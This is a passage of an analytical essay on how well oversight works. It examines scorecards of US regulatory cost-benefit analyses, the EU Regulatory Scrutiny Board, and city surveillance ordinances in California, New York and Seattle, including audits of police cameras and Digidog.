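The share of rules for which agencies monetised both costs and benefits ranges from about 15% to 63%, mostly because the studies count different rules. Cecot and Hahn's 167 rules and the White House totals include "transfer" rules, which govern how the government pays for programmes such as Medicare or student grants. Agencies seldom weigh the costs and benefits of transfer rules, and the tax specialists Speck quotes think they should not have to. Without these rules, Cecot and Hahn's share rises from 22% to a little over 30%. Ellig's 63% covers only rules that require or forbid something.

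For a closer comparison with Ellig's figure, we can count only the 30 rules from 2023 that had a dollar figure for benefits, costs or both. Nineteen of them, also 63%, had figures for both. The same calculation for 2020 to 2022 gives 34%, so 2023 alone is weak evidence of usual practice. Agencies probably monetise at least some benefits and some costs for between a third and two-thirds of the large rules where monetising makes sense. They compare the net benefits of real alternatives less often, for perhaps three rules in ten.

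### What the scores can show

A low score is fairly strong evidence that an analysis did not show the agency its plan was the best one, since an analysis with no estimate of benefits and no alternatives cannot show that. There are exceptions. Hahn and Dudley note that a rule making factories disclose their use of toxic chemicals would score badly however hard the EPA worked, because the benefits of information are so hard to quantify.

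High scores are less informative than low ones. Hahn and Dudley's scorecard gave high marks to the EPA's analysis of its ozone standard, which other economists had sharply criticised. The agency had not substantiated its cost estimates and had ignored that ozone blocks some harmful ultraviolet light. Ellig describes a worse case, the Department of Agriculture's proposal to inspect catfish plants. A risk assessment had found one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. The department assumed that catfish carried salmonella as often as chicken does, and predicted that inspection would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to the fish. That prediction would still count as a quantified benefit on a checklist.

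Agencies may also be more likely to leave out results that don't suit them. Hahn and Dudley report that in the earlier study of 48 rules, 31 analyses contained enough figures for a reader to calculate net benefits. Benefits exceeded costs in about three-quarters of the cases where the agency had done the calculation itself, but in only about a third of those where it had not. The sample is small, and an agency might reasonably omit a total when important benefits have no price. But the pattern is what we would expect if officials wrote the analysis to defend a decision, and a simple count of missing items would not have shown it.

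In Cecot and Hahn's sample, monetised benefits exceeded monetised costs in 33 of 37 analyses. Agencies may have been choosing better rules than before, or they may have been monetising mainly when the result was favourable. The scorecard cannot separate these explanations or show what the agency would have done without the analysis. Ellig (2015) may well be right that agencies often seem to write analyses to justify earlier decisions, but his scores measure only what the agencies wrote, so they cannot show when the agencies decided.

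Case studies can reveal more because each follows a single decision. Ellig and Williams cite Scott Farrow's study of a 2004 EPA rule on how power plants draw in cooling water, which can kill fish. Farrow concluded that the agency had considered a cheaper way of meeting the standard, with potential savings of about $3 billion a year, and had chosen a much less burdensome approach. A handful of such cases can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that it would be a mistake to assume that the 59% that gave no explanation made no use of the analysis.

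An analysis can also be useful after it has failed to influence the agency. In 2018, the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed to loosen fuel economy standards for cars. Cecot and Hahn describe how outside scholars and the EPA's own science advisers examined one of the models behind the proposal and found errors serious enough to change the balance of costs and benefits. They could do this only because the agencies had published their work. None of the scorecards measures this kind of usefulness, though Cecot and Hahn's comes closest because it records whether agencies link to their models. Fewer than half of the analyses that named a model linked to any.

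### Who does the grading

Most of the graders favour economic analysis of regulation, and many work at institutions sceptical of regulation itself. Hahn ran a joint centre of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution. Mercatus runs the Report Card and also sends agencies comments on their proposed rules. Cecot taught at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School, where a research centre supported her study with Hahn.

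This probably matters more for the choice of questions than for the answers. An agency loses points on the Report Card if it cannot prove a market failure or similar problem, even if Congress has ordered it to regulate, as Congress did with catfish. But GAO, which has no stake in the argument, found that 63% of the rules it reviewed lacked net benefits, and the White House's own counts are also unfavorable. Ellig and Morrall also say that people with detailed knowledge of particular rules usually thought the Report Card was too lenient.

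The best-known replies concern a different kind of scorecard, one that adds up the costs and benefits of many rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attacked studies of this kind by Hahn and by Morrall, which concluded that regulation often cost more than it was worth. Such totals depend on disputed estimates of what a life or a cleaner river is worth. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the checklists, because a reviewer can check whether an analysis includes any alternatives without relying on those estimates.

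A more serious objection is that a better score does not necessarily mean a better rule. Every author here accepts this in some form, and Ellig and Morrall warn readers not to draw conclusions about particular regulations from their grades. Other researchers have since used the Report Card scores in regressions to study the causes and effects of good analysis.

### US review since 2025

Executive Order 14192, which President Donald Trump signed in January 2025, requires an agency to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one. It also replaced OMB's 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis with the 2003 version, on which the Mercatus criteria are based. For fiscal year 2025, agencies had to bring the total added cost of their new rules well below zero. OMB's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones,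 a ratio of 129 to 1, and reports savings of $211.8 billion in present value.

The two sides of the ratio are counted differently. The 646 actions include changes to guidance and policies, according to OMB's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, and only 218 altered the Code of Federal Regulations. By contrast, a new rule counts only if it is significant and imposes a cost, under a definition quoted in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, a favourable account by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity.

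Under Executive Order 12866, an agency repealing a significant rule must still consider the benefits the public will lose, but the headline figure is for cost savings. The White House's *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* (2025) notes in a footnote that money a rule saves people, such as through lower fuel bills, should be subtracted from the savings from repealing it, and that agencies differ in how they record such benefits. The omission of health benefits is a larger gap. The 19 fully monetised rules of 2023 had estimated costs of $10 billion to $12 billion a year and benefits of $31 billion to $49 billion, in 2001 dollars. If agencies repealed all of them, a tally of compliance costs would show savings of at least $10 billion a year, although the public would lose benefits worth about three times as much or more by the agencies' own estimates.

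The programme has since grown. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, reports that a regulatory plan published in 2026 targets 702 rules and projects savings of $1.5 trillion. An agency under this kind of pressure has less reason to analyse benefits carefully, because doing so does not help it reach its target.

By contrast, the extension of OIRA review to independent agencies in 2025 applies the duty to analyse where practice was weakest. Of 43 significant rules from those agencies in the period Cecot and Hahn studied, only 13 came with any monetised cost or benefit. None of the agencies' summaries for those 13 rules mentioned how the analysis related to the decision.

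### The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

These American graders work outside the agencies and have no power to stop a rule. *Counting Regulatory Benefits and Costs* (Hahn and Litan, 2005) urged the European Union to set up a strong central unit to evaluate its regulatory proposals. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, created its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015. The board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, reads draft impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative.

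In most years the board has given a negative first opinion to between a quarter and a half of the drafts. The responsible department must then revise its assessment and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion, the proposal can go ahead only if a vice-president of the Commission puts it to all the commissioners for a decision.

This gives a grade some consequence, unlike a grade on the American scorecards. But the board judges the quality of the assessment, not the merits of the policy, so a department can often satisfy it by rewriting the document. A first refusal does a department little harm when everyone expects a second attempt. The high rate of negative opinions is good evidence that the board reads critically. To learn whether it changes policy, one would have to compare the proposals themselves before and after a negative opinion.

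The board also has little to examine when the Commission skips the full assessment. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had treated them as urgent and made them without a full impact assessment. Anjinho accepted that it must sometimes act quickly, but found that it had not properly justified departing from its own rules, and recommended that it apply them predictably and consistently. Her recommendations do not bind the Commission, which still decides when a proposal is too urgent to assess in full.

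## What city reviewers and inspectors found under surveillance ordinances

Most city councils with a surveillance ordinance can refuse the technology itself, unlike the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Evidence on how they use that power is patchier than evidence on federal analyses. It comes from council records, review participants and, in New York, an inspector general with access to police files.

### Which ordinances were in use

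Mailyn Fidler, a legal scholar, searched public records from the 14 localities that had passed surveillance ordinances by August 2020. In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (2020), she classed seven as active and four as inactive. The laws in Madison and New York City were too new to judge, and she could not tell from public documents whether Nashville had put its law into effect. She concluded that 50 to 60 percent of localities had some active oversight, on average two and a half years after passing the law. Seven of 14 is 50 percent, or 58 percent without the two newest laws.

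The places labeled "active" had done very different amounts of work. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had approved purchases or use policies, demanded revisions and completed annual reports. Seattle had approved some technology and begun annual reporting. Fidler credited Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco only with reporting. However, her longer paper, *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (2020), says Berkeley's council had properly reviewed one policy, for body cameras, two years after passing its ordinance. So only four of the 14 places, or five counting Berkeley, had decided anything about a particular technology.

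The inactive places were Somerville and Lawrence in Massachusetts, Palo Alto in California and Yellow Springs in Ohio. They tend to be smaller, and Fidler suggests they may have had nothing to review. In Yellow Springs, a village of about 3,700 people, she found no record of any new surveillance equipment since the law passed. She adds that the village might have bought something without going through the process, and council records would look the same either way.

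She concluded that most cities that had tried to regulate surveillance were "implementing quality ordinances and adhering to them". That is generous when only half the localities were active, but she does have cases where the law made a difference. In one, Berkeley's city manager did not follow the ordinance when trying to acquire a service that takes panoramic pictures of the city's streets. The mayor and several councillors objected, and the purchase went back through the required steps, including a written use policy.

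Fidler also compares how two police forces used stingrays, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate mobile phones. Oakland's police, who had to report every use, used theirs three times in 2017, always in homicide investigations. Baltimore's log for 2014 ran to more than 30 pages, and only about 14% of the uses concerned homicides. She rightly calls this an anecdote. California passed a law against warrantless use of these devices in 2015, so state law may explain Oakland's limited use as much as the city's rules do.

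### One refusal in seven California jurisdictions

*Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) reports that seven Californian jurisdictions had surveillance ordinances as of January 2022. Their governing bodies had permanently rejected one proposal and sent several back for more analysis or changes to the policy. None had ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had.

There was only one rejection across the seven jurisdictions. Santa Clara County's policies covered more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about ten policies each, for a total of roughly 190. Approval rates can mislead, as the example of the two councils with perfect records showed, but councils were clearly not regularly turning technology down.

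The paper is unsigned and presents the record as a success. It was written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt an ordinance and a privacy commission, and draws on an analysis by Secure Justice, a non-profit organisation led by Brian Hofer, a longtime member of Oakland's privacy commission. It argues that comments from the public and outside experts usually produce several amendments, after which the council adopts the policy. The low refusal rate was a selling point, because officials in Portland might have feared that such a law would paralyse their departments. The paper quotes the police chief of Davis, who says the council "has approved most of what we've asked for" and that the real goal was disclosure.

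Some of its other inferences are weak. The paper takes the fact that nobody had disciplined an employee for breaking one of the laws as a sign that staff were complying, but it could equally mean that nobody was checking. The paper also presents it as reassuring that the seven laws had led to only three legal actions. One of these was presumably Hofer's own. In September 2021, four months before the date of the count, he explained a lawsuit against Oakland by writing that the legislation was "failing to work in Oakland and the other jurisdictions". He blamed police culture, distrust of the police's data, and volunteer commissioners' lack of access to the underlying records. Hofer could reasonably want such a law to spread while suing a city for ignoring it, but the paper for Portland includes only the encouraging evidence.

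Its most useful evidence is a comment from Michael Ford, who managed parking and mobility programmes in Oakland's transport department. He said the topics the ordinance required him to cover had prompted his staff and vendors to address issues they might have overlooked. Advocates chose the quotation, and parking is an easier case than policing. Still, Ford describes a kind of improvement that happens before a council votes and would not show up in a count of refusals.

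### Southerland's objection

Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, sees a risk of rubber-stamping in much the same record. *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, a draft of his article published in 2023, examines Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle through public records, news reports and interviews. Southerland wants to end police use of surveillance technology altogether, so he gives less credit than the advocates who wrote to Portland do when a policy is amended and then approved. His evidence is worth considering even for readers who do not share that aim.

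He argues that the advisory bodies lack power, because a council can ignore their recommendations without giving a reason and police officers who break an approved policy face few consequences. The bodies also lack capacity. Members may be unpaid volunteers, and the documents they review are long and technical. Seattle's report on police licence plate readers runs to 353 pages. San Francisco's advisory board also lacked independence, since city officials held all but one of its eight seats.

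Berkeley's police commission had approved all four technologies submitted to it, and Southerland found little public record of any objections. The city's reports discussed costs mainly in dollars and treated civil liberties mainly as a matter of data security. The city justified GPS trackers by their effectiveness in "apprehending bike thieves" but gave no figures. Its only evidence that body cameras were beneficial was a 2013 study from another Californian city. This material would fill the headings that Berkeley's ordinance requires, but it would not help a councillor judge whether the benefits outweighed the costs.

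Southerland also points out that most early reviews concerned technology the police already used. Refusing a tool that officers rely on is harder than refusing one they have never had, which helps explain why no Californian council had ordered a department to stop using anything. This is partly a point in the laws' favour, since a council might be stricter once it had cleared the backlog and begun reviewing new purchases. Southerland accepts that we may never know how often the police dropped an idea because of the law.

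Despite his criticisms, Southerland thinks the laws are worth having because they expose hidden tools and give opponents a way to seek bans. He reports bans on particular technologies in all four places. But according to the paper written for Portland, the facial recognition bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley were pre-emptive. The councils ruled out every possible use without weighing a department's report.

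### Tools that officials do not recognise

A review starts only if someone recognises the tool as surveillance technology. Fidler reports that Seattle's first ordinance, from 2013, defined the term around hardware. The weakness came to light when the police bought software for monitoring social media without telling the council. The city rewrote the law in 2017.

A wider definition solved only part of the problem. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) studied the new Seattle law and surveyed efforts in five other cities. In several notable cases, city employees did not realise that technologies the law covered relied on algorithms or machine learning. Their reports to a council could therefore explain in full how long a plate reader's images are kept and who can see them, but omit how often the software misreads a plate.

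Young and colleagues recommend that laws distinguish more finely between kinds of analytic and information systems, and that cities build risk assessment tools into the process. The second idea seems more promising, because a finer legal category is little help to an official who doesn't know what the tool contains, but a checklist can require that official to ask the vendor.

### What Oakland's commission added

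Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, a standing body of volunteers, reads each impact report and use policy and votes on a recommendation before the city council decides. It also reviews the yearly reports on approved tools.

The minutes that Southerland cites show that it changed the rules in some detail. It approved a policy for live-streaming cameras only after adding a requirement for written notice whenever the police used them to watch protests or other protected activity. It approved drones on the condition that the city buy a model with no capabilities beyond those the policy allowed, so that officers would have no extra functions to misuse.

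In another review, the commission discovered that a crime analysis tool included predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The commission proposed a ban, and in January 2021 the council barred the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The commission also opposed a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Chinatown, which would have shared footage with the police. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the money went to street lighting. This is one of the clearest cases in the public record of sponsors withdrawing a proposal because reviewers were going to object.

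The commission began reviewing licence plate readers in March 2019. In February 2021 it recommended a two-year ban, largely because the police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests to share data or delivered annual reports. The police kept the data for two years, but commissioners who studied the department's emails found that most searches took place within 48 hours of collection. They found one case in which the readers had been instrumental in solving a crime. The police continued to use the readers while Hofer's lawsuit proceeded.

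Fidler lists plate readers among three technologies whose policies Oakland had approved by 2020, but Southerland describes a review still under way in 2021, so even approvals are hard to count. The same department had delivered its annual report on stingrays every year, so its record depends heavily on the tool.

In 2025 Oakland's commission voted 4–2 against a wider policy for Flock Safety cameras. The city council approved the Flock contract anyway that December, by 7–1, with extra limits on sharing the data. Evidently the commission's review was more than a formality, but the council did not feel bound by it. How much the extra limits matter depends on whether anybody can check the records, a problem Hofer raised in 2021.

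### New York's policies, as inspected in 2022

New York's POST Act requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy" covering ten topics at least 90 days before they use a new technology. The act requires no outside approval, but the inspector general for the police must audit the department every year.

*DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2022) examined the first 36 policies. The department's inspector general's office concluded that the police had "largely complied" with the duty to publish. But it also concluded that it could not carry out the audit the law required, because most of the policies were too general to tell whether officers were following them.

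Investigators measured the repetition by counting, for each section of the plate reader policy, how many of the 36 policies had identical or nearly identical text.

| Section | Policies sharing the text | What the inspector general found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 0% | Differences between tools that share a policy |
| Retention, access and use of data | 83% | Which of several retention periods applies |
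| Outside bodies with access | 67% | The agencies' names, the data they get and the limits on each |
| Health and safety | 92% | Any search for existing tests or warnings |
| Unequal effects | 86% | The effects of the technology itself |

Some repetition is harmless, since the same password rules may well apply to every database. The health and safety sections are harder to excuse, because in 33 policies the police wrote that they knew of no health and safety issues, and they told investigators they had done no new research to look for any.

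The section on unequal effects went wrong partly because of the law's wording. The act requires the police to address the disparate impact of the *policy*, not of the technology. Other laws already forbid the police to write a biased policy, so on a literal reading they could only answer that it had no disparate impact. Five of the 36 policies also discussed the technology. All 36 opened the section by claiming that safeguards reduce the risk of "impartial and biased law enforcement". The drafters surely meant "partial", and the error's repetition suggests that nobody read the sentence closely.

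Public comment changed little. The police received 7,819 comments and flagged 95% as potential spam. They said the other 427 or so were identical and came from template forms on two advocacy groups' websites. Three police lawyers reviewed them all. Some comments pointed out that the drafts on facial recognition and social media used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" without defining them. The police responded by deleting the terms, which was legal but left readers with less information than the drafts had given them.

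The inspector general examined those two policies more closely and found problems that readers could not have spotted from the text. The police had written that human review could correct mistaken facial recognition matches, citing a federal study they did not name. When investigators asked for it, the police pointed to work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had stated that the interaction of people and machines was beyond the work's scope. According to the social media policy, officers saw only information that was public or allowed by users' privacy settings. This was accurate, but officers created fake accounts to gain access that the settings would otherwise have denied them. The police kept no history of searches in the tool and did not know whether the vendor did, so nobody could check for misuse.

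### Digidog and four other new tools

The inspector general also objected to how the police grouped technologies. The best-known example is Digidog, a 70-pound walking robot made by Boston Dynamics that carries cameras. The police covered it in their policy on "situational awareness cameras", which did not discuss its mobility, safety or ownership. They said they grouped technologies because they had 180 days to publish everything, many tools worked in similar ways, and officers would have fewer repetitive policies to memorise. These reasons have some merit, but grouping also lets the police start using a new device without the 90 days' notice by assigning it to an existing category.

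The city had already retired the first Digidog in April 2021. According to Southerland, the outcry followed a video of the robot walking beside its handlers, so people were reacting to the robot itself and probably not to anything in a policy document.

New York City's police brought back Digidog, a robot dog, in 2023, along with four other tools. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), published in May by the city's Department of Investigation, found that the police had issued no new policy for any of the five. For four of them, the police instead attached addenda, which require no public comment, to existing policies. Those four were a security robot, a device that attaches GPS trackers to moving cars, a fingerprint app, and an app that shows police data about whatever location an officer points a phone at.

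The inspector general accepted addenda as the right form for those four, but all the addenda left out required information, such as how long the apps' data would be kept. In Digidog's case, the police had leased a basic robot in 2021 and bought two better ones in 2023. The new robots could build three-dimensional maps, analyse the air, handle objects and measure temperatures, but the police disclosed none of this in the camera policy or its addendum. The police thought the robot needed no addendum because the 2021 policy already mentioned it.

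At a council hearing in December 2023, the police said that the act did not require a separate policy for "each type of hardware". The inspector general had told the police in 2022 to stop grouping similar tools, but by 2024 the office accepted grouping if the tools were substantially similar in capability and use and the policy named each one. This rule is more workable, but Digidog still does not meet it. The practical harm was probably small, since the city used the robots only twice in 2023, once when the fire department sent one into a collapsed parking garage. The precedent matters more, because the same reasoning would cover a machine that the police used every day.

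Seattle, like New York, has reused an existing report. Seattle Information Technology's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) lists two surveillance technologies for the quarter. One was covered by an existing report on tools for extracting data from phones, and the other was exempt.

### Drones, and the response to the audits

In a third report, in December 2024, the inspector general found that the police had used drones in ways that departed from the published policy. This is a more serious finding than vague wording, and it was possible only because the drone policy was specific enough for officers to depart from.

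The police rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations made in 2022, and the inspector general could not compel them to accept any. The city council had that power, and in 2025 it amended the POST Act to write several of the recommendations into law, including a requirement that the police regularly give the inspector general an itemised list of surveillance technologies. The list that the police showed investigators in 2022 grouped some tools together and did not describe what each tool could do. A full itemised list would let an inspector find the tools that no policy describes. The audits therefore had an effect, but only after more than two years and a new law.

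### What approvals and inspections can each show

Approval records show whether a council made a decision, how often it refused and, if the city keeps the drafts, what changed between them. They cover only the proposals that reached the council. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) gives a sense of how much these records leave out. Of 105 requests for privacy review, officials decided that one technology needed a new impact report and that thirteen fell under existing reports or exemptions. Most of the rest were presumably ordinary software, but staff made those judgments before any councillor voted, and an approval rate would not reveal any mistakes among them.

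An inspector can test whether a document is true and whether officers obey it. If New York's council had voted on the facial recognition policy, its members would probably have accepted the federal study without checking it. But this kind of inspection does not settle whether a tool is worth having, and the POST Act does not require anyone to address that question.

Oakland's commissioners came closest to answering that question when they compared a two-year retention period with records of actual use, which showed that most searches took place within two days. New York police kept no such records for their social media tool, so neither a council with a veto nor an inspector with full access could have made the same comparison.

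## Seattle and San Diego from ordinance to outcome

Seattle's surveillance ordinance took effect in September 2017. Like Berkeley's, it requires an impact report and the city council's approval before a department acquires a new surveillance technology. *Annual Surveillance Usage Review for 2018* (Judge and Jones, 2020) lists the report's required contents. They resemble Berkeley's but don't include a finding that benefits outweigh harms, so the council can weigh the two however it likes.

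San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022 and soon had about 300 technologies waiting for review. Seattle started with 28 and took about seven years to review them.

### Seattle's backlog

The city already owned the 28 tools, which its chief technology officer listed in November 2017. It did not invite public comment on the first group until October 2018. The council received no finished reports that year, and the Community Surveillance Working Group, a seven-member body that advises the council and mayor on these reports, did not meet. Lisa Judge, the inspector general for the police, and David Jones, the city auditor, were supposed to check whether departments were obeying their approved reports, but none had been approved.

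Much of the delay came from the work each report required. Departments had to hold public meetings, answer comments in writing and complete a racial equity assessment. The law's broad definition also covered some ordinary equipment. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* includes the fire department's dispatch software and a spotting scope that the electricity utility uses to read meters from a distance.

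The council approved the police plate readers in April 2021 and finished the last of the 28 reviews in 2024. Departments kept using their tools in the meantime, so the delay had little effect on them. The register records approval for every group of reports, but that is little evidence of how the council would treat a tool that nobody yet relied on.

According to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025), the city then took 16 of the 28 off its list in September 2024. It had stopped using some of them, and it regrouped or dropped others after reapplying its criteria. The city therefore spent some of those seven years reviewing tools that it soon decided it no longer needed to track. Seattle Information Technology suggested that the council rethink the ordinance, perhaps using the ACLU's model as a guide,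 partly because one department bore most of the compliance burden.

The ordinance requires a yearly assessment of whether surveillance falls more heavily on some communities, but according to the same report, departments were struggling to collect the data. Many of the tools were never designed to record it, so faster reviews would not solve the problem. The police could report that they had spread plate readers evenly across precincts, but they kept no figures on who the suspects were when they used Callyo, which disguises phone numbers and records calls in undercover work. The transport department found more traffic cameras per mile on some routes in disadvantaged areas, and pointed out that this meant both more surveillance of the people there and better traffic management for them. Staff nevertheless concluded that the ordinance was contributing to the city's racial justice goals.

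### The camera proposal of 2024

In February 2024 Mayor Bruce Harrell's administration published draft reports on three linked police technologies: street cameras, microphones that locate gunshots, and software for a real-time crime centre. Analysts at such a centre combine live and stored video from many cameras with police databases, often while officers are on their way to an emergency. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) quotes an auditor who called the result "really a different kind of technology" from ordinary street cameras.

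Public comment ran until 12 April, and on 31 May the mayor dropped the gunshot microphones. Cascade PBS (2024) reported that this was because cost estimates had exceeded the approved budget, so the decision is not clear evidence that the review process worked.

The other two technologies went ahead despite strong objections. In July 2024 the Community Surveillance Working Group urged the mayor and council not to install the cameras. Barnett reports that the group was worried about privacy and free speech, and thought cameras trained on "high-crime" neighbourhoods could lead to overpolicing of minority communities. The Seattle Office for Civil Rights warned that parts of the plan could worsen racial disparities. The city had proposed the pilot to prevent gun violence and human trafficking. According to *Seattle Council Greenlights Police Surveillance Expansion, Ignoring Community Objections*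 (Sundberg, 2025), the office also noted in its report that existing research did not show cameras or crime centres to be effective against either.

The council approved both technologies on 8 October 2024. As the ordinance intended, councillors had the department's case, the public's comments and two critical assessments before they voted. They were free to disagree with their advisers, and they had a reasonable answer to the doubts about effectiveness because the legislation committed the city to evaluate the pilot once it was running.

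The police stated in advance how they would judge success. Their website listed sensible measures: less violent crime, response times to the most urgent calls, no increase in signs of excessive police presence, a measure of unequal impact, and greater public trust and feelings of safety. The list did not include the number of investigations in which someone viewed camera footage, although officials later relied heavily on figures of that kind.

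### A larger pilot, still unevaluated

The crime centre opened in spring 2025. On 9 September the council voted 7–2 to add cameras in three more neighbourhoods and to let the police bring in feeds from the transport department's 365 traffic cameras. The evaluation had not begun. The new police cameras would cost $1.025 million, plus yearly maintenance.

Under Seattle's ordinance, this expansion was a "material update" to two existing reports. An update needs a council vote, but the city's advisory working group does not have to write another assessment of the effects on privacy and civil liberties. Seattle Information Technology says the group was only notified. The rule makes sense for small changes, because repeating the whole process for each one would have slowed the city further. But in this case it left the working group, which had opposed the original, smaller programme, with no formal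 part in judging the expansion.

Opponents still had many chances to object. More than 100 people came to the meeting to argue against the expansion, and 17 state legislators wrote to ask for a pause. The Office for Civil Rights advised the council not to pass the bills, and the Community Police Commission, a city oversight body, also opposed them. By then, many critics worried most that federal immigration authorities could obtain the footage.

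Police chief Shon Barnes sent councillors a memo two days before the vote. The Seattle Police Department pointed out that many of the objections were about plate readers, which the proposal did not expand. That was fair, but it did not address the concern about who could obtain the video. Mayor Harrell called the cameras good technology and suggested that critics did not live in the areas with the worst safety problems. Bob Kettle, who sponsored the bills and chaired the public safety committee, said that councillors heard every day from residents who never came to meetings.

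According to Sundberg, councillors who favoured the expansion responded to the weak evidence on violent crime by saying that the cameras were for investigations, particularly of property crime. Cameras may well be better suited to that. But almost any result can count as a success if the purpose can change after approval. The council had approved the cameras to prevent shootings and was now expanding their use for a different reason, without asking the police to make a new case.

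Violent crime was 23% lower from January to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and homicides were down 43%. Sundberg notes that the cameras cannot be credited with these declines, because they were not running for the first few months of the year.

Council President Sara Nelson argued that expanding a pilot early had a precedent, since the council had done the same with its civilian crisis response department. The precedent shows that the council did not consider evaluation a condition of expansion, and the ordinance did not require it to.

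Public opposition produced one substantive change. A unanimously passed amendment authorised a 60-day pause if anyone obtained surveillance data for federal civil immigration enforcement. Kettle sponsored it with Alexis Mercedes Rinck, who voted against the expansion. The city would be acting after the data had been obtained, but the threat of a shutdown might make the police and their supplier more careful.

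### Mayor Wilson's pause

Katie Wilson had opposed the expansion while running for mayor. In March 2026, a few months after taking office, she put most of it on hold. The police had not yet received the new cameras from Axon, so pausing was easier than removing equipment would have been.

Mayor Wilson said in prepared remarks (Seattle Mayor's Office, *Mayor Wilson announces next steps on surveillance pilot project*) that it was "not good governance" to expand a pilot without fully evaluating its impacts. She kept the existing cameras running except one that overlooked a clinic providing reproductive and gender-affirming care. She also suspended the plate readers until the police could comply with a new state law. Cameras near the sports stadiums would go up for the World Cup but stay off unless there was a credible threat.

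The pause resulted more from an election than from the ordinance. The council had approved the expansion, and most members had not changed their minds. If Harrell had won, the cameras would probably have gone up without further review.

Wilson commissioned an audit of privacy and data governance from the Policing Project, a research group at New York University School of Law. A separate team at the University of Pennsylvania was already studying whether the cameras worked. Barnett reports that Wilson said she would probably go ahead if the New York audit raised no serious worries about data reaching the federal government. She had criticised the city for expanding before a full evaluation, but her own condition concerned only the possible harms, and she had not promised to wait for the Pennsylvania study of the benefits.

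The city's choice of the Policing Project as auditor raised a question about independence. Chief Barnes sat on the group's advisory board and left the board after the city selected the group. Axon had also funded the group's work for the company's ethics board from 2019 to 2022, when the group resigned over Axon's plan for drones armed with Tasers. The resignation is some evidence of the group's independence, as are its eventual findings, which contained little that favoured the police. The group's general preference for regulating police technology rather than banning it is a more relevant limitation, because it made a recommendation to remove the cameras unlikely from the start.

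Supporters of the cameras thought the delay was dangerous. In the Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified*, Kettle demanded that the city turn on the new cameras before the World Cup. The release credited the crime centre with helping to solve at least 561 violent crime cases by the end of February 2026. Kettle argued that waiting for a credible threat made little sense because attackers do not always give warning. Wilson turned on the stadium cameras during the tournament, citing a threat she did not specify.

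### What the city's own inspectors found

In the last days of September 2026, the city's inspector general published a first annual review of the camera programme, and the city auditor, who covers departments other than the police, published a separate report.

The inspector general found that the police and city leaders had not sufficiently considered private cameras when they wrote and approved the impact reports. Businesses can connect their cameras directly to the crime centre, and owners can register cameras and offer to share footage on request. KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026) put the total of connected or registered cameras at more than 1,300.

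Seattle's mayor and council both described a network of 62 police cameras. But Sundberg (2026), in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, counts approximately 308 cameras at 62 locations, because a single pole usually holds several.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | Places with police cameras | Sundberg |
| About 308 | Individual police cameras at those places | Sundberg |
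| More than 500 | Police, transport and private cameras connected to the centre | Barnett |
| About 900 | Private cameras whose owners will share footage on request | Barnett |
| More than 1,300 | All cameras connected or registered | KIRO 7 |

None of these figures is wrong, but a resident who heard "62 cameras" would have had a poor idea of what the police could see. An estimate of the harm to privacy also depends on which figure it uses.

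The inspector general's second main finding was that the software let analysts open any police camera without entering a case number or other justification, although policy forbade them to watch people without a reason. Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), an article on an activist news site that quotes the review at length, reports the inspector general's conclusion that the police had no way to prevent, control or audit this misuse. The review also found five places where cameras could see into private areas, such as apartment or hotel windows.

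The inspector general also found no record in the 2025 activity logs of analysts sharing surveillance data with outside bodies. Only 33 of the more than 1,200 users of the wider evidence system had access to the plate reader database. The logs could show whether someone had sent a video to another agency, but not why an analyst had spent ten minutes watching a particular street corner.

The review recommended that the police require a reason for each viewing by 16 October and adopt rules for private cameras by March 2027. Both measures could have been in the 2024 impact reports.

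Sundberg reports that the two reviews also found that the crime centre was streaming video from traffic cameras it had no authority to use, and that federal agencies had access to data from the transport department's cameras. Axios' *How Seattle's surveillance could threaten its safe haven promises* (2025) describes earlier warnings in the auditor's 2024 review, which found the transport department only partly compliant, with missing records of camera placement, incomplete access logs and inconsistent deletion. In September 2025 the council voted to connect these cameras to the police network.

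### The Policing Project audit

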